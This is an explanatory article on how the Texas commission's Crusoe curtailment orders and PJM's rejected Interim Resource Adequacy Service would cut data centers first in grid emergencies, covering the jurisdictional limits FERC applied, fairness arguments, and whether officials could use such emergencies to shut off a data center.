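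The commission has since adopted a rule for these cases, in Project No. 58479. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), the standard conditions require a data center to be able to curtail fully, without payment, within 30 minutes of an ERCOT emergency instruction. The data center may not join programs that pay customers to reduce demand, or avoid curtailment by citing generation it has arranged elsewhere.

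### The Crusoe orders

The commission first applied section 39.169 to two data centers that Crusoe, a developer of AI computing sites, planned next to the Goodnight wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. The wind farm can produce up to 265.5 MW. On April 23, 2026, in Docket No. 58881, the commission required the first, Crusoe Load One, to be able to cut 265.5 MW within 30 minutes. On July 24, in Docket No. 59220, it approved Crusoe Load Two, a 260 MW data center planned with Google, with the same 30-minute requirement. Together the two sites must be able to cut 525.5 MW.

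Crusoe and its partners called this double-counting. They argued that the grid was losing at most 265.5 MW of wind power and that Load One's obligation already made up for that. In their view, section 39.169 allowed the commission to replace the lost generation but not to control every customer on the site.

The commission answered that both data centers share the same connection to the grid. If Load One shuts down in an emergency while the wind farm is at full output, but Load Two keeps running, Load Two takes 260 MW of that output and leaves 5.5 MW for everyone else. If the wind farm were producing only 100 MW, Load Two would use all of it and draw another 160 MW from the grid. Only a full cut at both sites guarantees that the wind farm's power reaches other customers.

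ERCOT's broader concern was that if the wind farm's size limited the obligation, a developer could put a huge data center beside a tiny generator and leave most of the demand exempt. ERCOT was then handling requests to connect more than 233,000 MW of large loads, so it had good reason to care about the precedent. The companies' objection was still reasonable, because on a day with little wind, disconnecting the full load does much more than replace the output the grid has lost. The commission was using the co-location rules to make the whole site interruptible.

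Crusoe also objected that shutting down in 30 minutes could damage servers and lose data. According to White & Case's description of the order, the commission did not dispute that this might happen. It held that the grid's needs came first and that the companies had accepted the risk in exchange for a faster connection. But it agreed that ERCOT should give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". That should usually be long enough to save a training run's progress, though perhaps not to move every customer's live work to another data center.

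Another condition helps two local cooperatives, Golden Spread and Greenbelt, by excluding the curtailable load from the calculation of how much they must cut during load shedding. Golden Spread's members had faced a much larger share of any statewide cut because of new large loads in its area. The conditions bind any future owner of the site, and the companies must ask the commission to review the conditions between three and five years after the order.

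ERCOT's instruction would take Load Two off ERCOT's system, but it would not affect a building that runs only on the site's off-grid gas turbines. The wider site includes 933 MW of this generation under construction, far more than the two data centers use together. White & Case suggest that the 30-minute rule might encourage other developers to build long-lasting battery storage or sites with no grid connection. The rule is meant to make data centers easier to curtail, but ERCOT would be unable to curtail sites with no grid connection.

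### PJM's Interim Resource Adequacy Service

PJM has the same problem on a larger scale. It holds auctions to secure capacity, which is a commitment by power plants to be available, or by customers to reduce demand, in a future year. The July 2026 auction, for the year beginning in June 2028, secured 138,318 MW. That was 6,831 MW less than PJM's reliability requirement, according to *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter. PJM projects up to 70,000 MW of additional large load by 2038.

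PJM could have tried to turn some data centers away. Its independent market monitor, which watches the market for abuses, had filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM has this authority. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026, as RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* reports. FERC noted that NERC's standards require PJM to identify a capacity shortage but not to solve it.

PJM chose to connect the data centers and cut them first when power runs short. It filed this plan, Interim Resource Adequacy Service (IRAS), with FERC on August 13, 2026. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) describes the plan as part of a wider response that also included a special purchase of new generation.

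PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy*, issued by its board before the filing, describes an earlier version of the design. It defined a large load as a customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site. Any part of that demand not in service by June 1, 2027, counted as new, so a 30 MW site that grew to 60 MW after that date would have 30 MW of new large load. A data center could avoid IRAS by bringing its own new capacity, for example through a contract with a new power plant. It could also pay for new customers elsewhere to reduce their demand.

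Each year PJM would work out how much load to place under IRAS, using two quantities:

total under IRAS = the smaller of PJM's capacity shortage and the new large load without its own capacity

It would then divide the total among its zones, which mostly follow utility territories, in proportion to how much of this load each one had. Suppose the shortage is 6,831 MW, as in the July auction, and data centers have added 10,000 MW without bringing capacity. PJM would place 6,831 MW under IRAS, and a zone with a quarter of the new load would be responsible for about 1,708 MW. If data centers had added only 5,000 MW, all of it would be under IRAS and PJM would still be short by 1,831 MW. (PJM would also have adjusted these figures for the reserves it plans to hold.)

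The zone's figure was "not customer specific". The utility and the state would decide which data centers had to be ready. In an emergency, PJM would tell the utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility would have ten minutes to do it. Data centers could switch to backup power where their permits allowed it.

PJM would have used IRAS early, when it could not otherwise keep its required reserves or keep power flows within certain limits, but before it called on the customers it pays to reduce demand. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) places the step at the first level of energy emergency alert. PJM's existing manual load dump, which can cut power to homes, comes at the third level. Several other measures come between the two, including a maximum-generation order to power plants and a small reduction in voltage.

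### Why FERC rejected it

Under the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, while states regulate retail sales, meaning sales to the people and companies that use the power. A data center usually buys at retail from its local utility.

On October 9, 2026, FERC found that several provisions of PJM's plan seemed to "place obligations directly on eligible new large loads", most of which are retail customers. The plan would also "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". Gayed quotes both passages from FERC's order (Docket No. ER26-3515-000).

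PJM had expected trouble on this point, so it assigned megawatts to zones and left the choice of individual customers to the utilities and states. Its board acknowledged the "jurisdictional separation of responsibilities" in its design. But PJM would still have defined the group that had to be disconnected first, by size, by date and by whether a customer had brought new capacity, and the utility could have chosen only among customers in that group.

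FERC's other reason for the rejection was that the plan might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). According to *FERC Practice* (Troutman Energy Report, 2026), FERC rejected IRAS and the rules on bringing new capacity because they either appeared to be outside its jurisdiction or had not met the legal test of being just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. PJM had to show that its plan met this test and did not, so a better-supported plan could still succeed on any part that FERC has the power to approve. One commissioner, David Rosner, wrote a separate concurrence.

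FERC accepted the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of all such customers, effective October 12. Under the board's design, the registry would record each site's location, demand, and the size and fuel of its backup generators. PJM would share it with states, utilities and regulators under confidentiality rules. The registry would make it much easier than it is now for officials to find out which utility serves a particular data center and estimate how long it might run without the grid, though it would not list the software at the site.

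The ruling does not stop PJM from ordering ordinary load shedding, and it may not decide what happens to NERC's proposed rules for data centers. On October 21, NERC asked FERC to approve two new categories of registered company, one for owners of computational loads and one for operators. Those rules would also place duties directly on data centers, but NERC relies on section 215, which covers the grid's users as well.

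### Why Texas could do what PJM could not

Texas acted through its legislature, which has authority over retail customers in the state, and most of FERC's power over rates doesn't apply within ERCOT. PJM had to put its plan into a federal tariff, and FERC cannot approve tariff terms on matters that belong to the states. The two rulings are therefore consistent. The Texas commission never had to decide whether a regional grid operator could choose among retail customers, and FERC did not hold that cutting data centers first is always unlawful.

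FERC had signaled caution in June, when it ordered six grid operators to explain or revise their rules for connecting large loads. Its chairman, Laura Swett, said the orders did not intrude on the states' authority over retail sales, according to White & Case.

*FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, says the October ruling leaves the question "largely in the hands of states". Any state in PJM's area could pass a law like Senate Bill 6. The state would have a clear reason to make that law cover the last stage of an emergency, because when PJM orders a manual load dump, each utility must cut its own share of load. If data centers supplied that share, the state's residents would keep their power.

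The early cuts that PJM wanted are harder to win support for. If Virginia's data centers reduced their demand at the first alert level, the spare power would help customers across all of PJM, including those in states that had not asked their own data centers to cut back. A regional rule would have avoided this problem.

PJM does not appear to have refiled the plan, and no state in its area appears to have adopted a replacement since October. The deadline to request a rehearing passed in early November. The argument has moved to other proceedings. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that in November PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and new power plants in a single year-long review. Other grid operators' proposals dealt with flexible demand and with data centers that bring their own capacity.

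State ratepayer advocates and PJM's market monitor have also urged PJM to delay the capacity auction planned for December until it removes data centers from its demand forecast, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. They argued that holding the auction as planned would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. PJM's rejected plan would have made a similar change in later auctions by leaving out new large loads that did not bring their own supply.

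### Is it fair to cut data centers first?

PJM argued that a customer who adds to a shortage should bear more of the consequences. A company that connects a 300 MW data center without new generation makes an outage more likely for everyone already on the grid. Under IRAS, it could connect without waiting years for a new power plant, and in return it would give up some reliability. PJM also planned to credit data centers for the power they gave up, at half the rate that applies in its most serious events, and to charge the customers who benefited.

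Outages also harm some customers much more than others. Long outages killed people in Texas in 2021, whereas a data center with working generators may lose only fuel, and one without them loses money and computing time. This seems the best argument for cutting off data centers first, though it depends on what else the site does. Cutting off one that runs a hospital's software and has no backup could also endanger people.

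Opponents can point out that PJM's criteria had little to do with any of this. Two identical 60 MW data centers, one in service in May 2027 and the other in July, put the same strain on the grid, but IRAS would cover only the second. A 49 MW data center would be exempt whenever it opened. The exemption for new capacity also didn't depend on whether that capacity worked. If a data center's power plant broke down during an emergency, PJM would have penalized the plant, but the data center would still have been behind the others in line for disconnection. The plant could also be in a different zone from the data center.

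Any priority list is somewhat arbitrary, and federal law forbids only undue discrimination. A cutoff date is easier to justify if existing customers built their businesses on one set of terms and new ones know the terms before they invest. Texas also used a date, exempting everyone who connected before 2026. But PJM would have needed to explain why the date mattered more than a customer's size or the harm from disconnecting it.

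In the Crusoe case, Ensign Infrastructure, which took over the two data centers' grid-connected assets in March 2026, objected that the commission required it to curtail for free while barring it from programs that pay other customers to curtail. It argued that this favored power plants and left ERCOT with less controllable demand. The commission rejected the argument. One reason to support the commission is that a customer already required to curtail has nothing more to sell in the same emergency. But the ban also covers services ERCOT buys in normal conditions.

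Gayed objects to the whole approach on economic grounds, arguing that curtailment doesn't build power plants. He contrasts PJM's plan with a 20-year contract, announced three days before FERC's order, under which Google will buy 890 MW of new output from existing nuclear plants. But the first of that output won't arrive until about 2028, and the full amount may take until 2032, so a grid operator still has to decide whom to cut in the meantime.

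### An emergency is still the trigger

All these rules apply only when there is a problem on the grid. Texas utilities may use section 39.170(a) only during firm load shed. ERCOT can call on backup generators only after it has used its other market services. The Crusoe sites must respond to an instruction during a grid emergency, and PJM could have acted only if its reserves or power-flow limits were threatened. An official who thinks an AI system is dangerous cannot start any of these procedures. The Texas commission can add a condition under section 39.169 only if reliability requires it.

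The new rules make a real emergency easier to exploit. In 2021, a utility that agreed to an official's private request to cut off a data center on the transmission system would have had to depart from its usual practice. Under section 39.170(a), it has a protocol and the equipment ready, and it can defend the choice as what the legislature intended.

Section 37.0561(e) and the Crusoe conditions also make a false emergency less disruptive, because ERCOT's instruction under them can apply to a single site. With ordinary load shedding, an invented statewide shortage would cut off thousands of homes as well as the data center. Senate Bill 6 does not set out how ERCOT should choose among several data centers with backup generators, or require it to call on all of them at once. If only one site went off, far fewer people would have a reason to ask questions.

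The deception would still be hard to hide. ERCOT would first have to use the services it buys in the market, so dozens of companies would receive instructions to produce more power or use less. The law also requires ERCOT to treat a cut under section 37.0561(e) as firm load shed when it adjusts prices, so that prices reflect the emergency even though demand has fallen. Power traders would probably notice a price adjustment on a day when plants were idle.

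State officials have more influence over data centers that have not yet connected. On August 3, 2026, Governor Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center waiting to join the Texas grid, including who owns and controls it, how it will get its power and how much water it will use. ERCOT postponed the next stage of its study process for new large loads until the audit was complete. White & Case notes that the governor's letter only collects information and changes no policy. Even so, it delayed the whole queue when there was no shortage of power, but did not affect data centers that were already connected.
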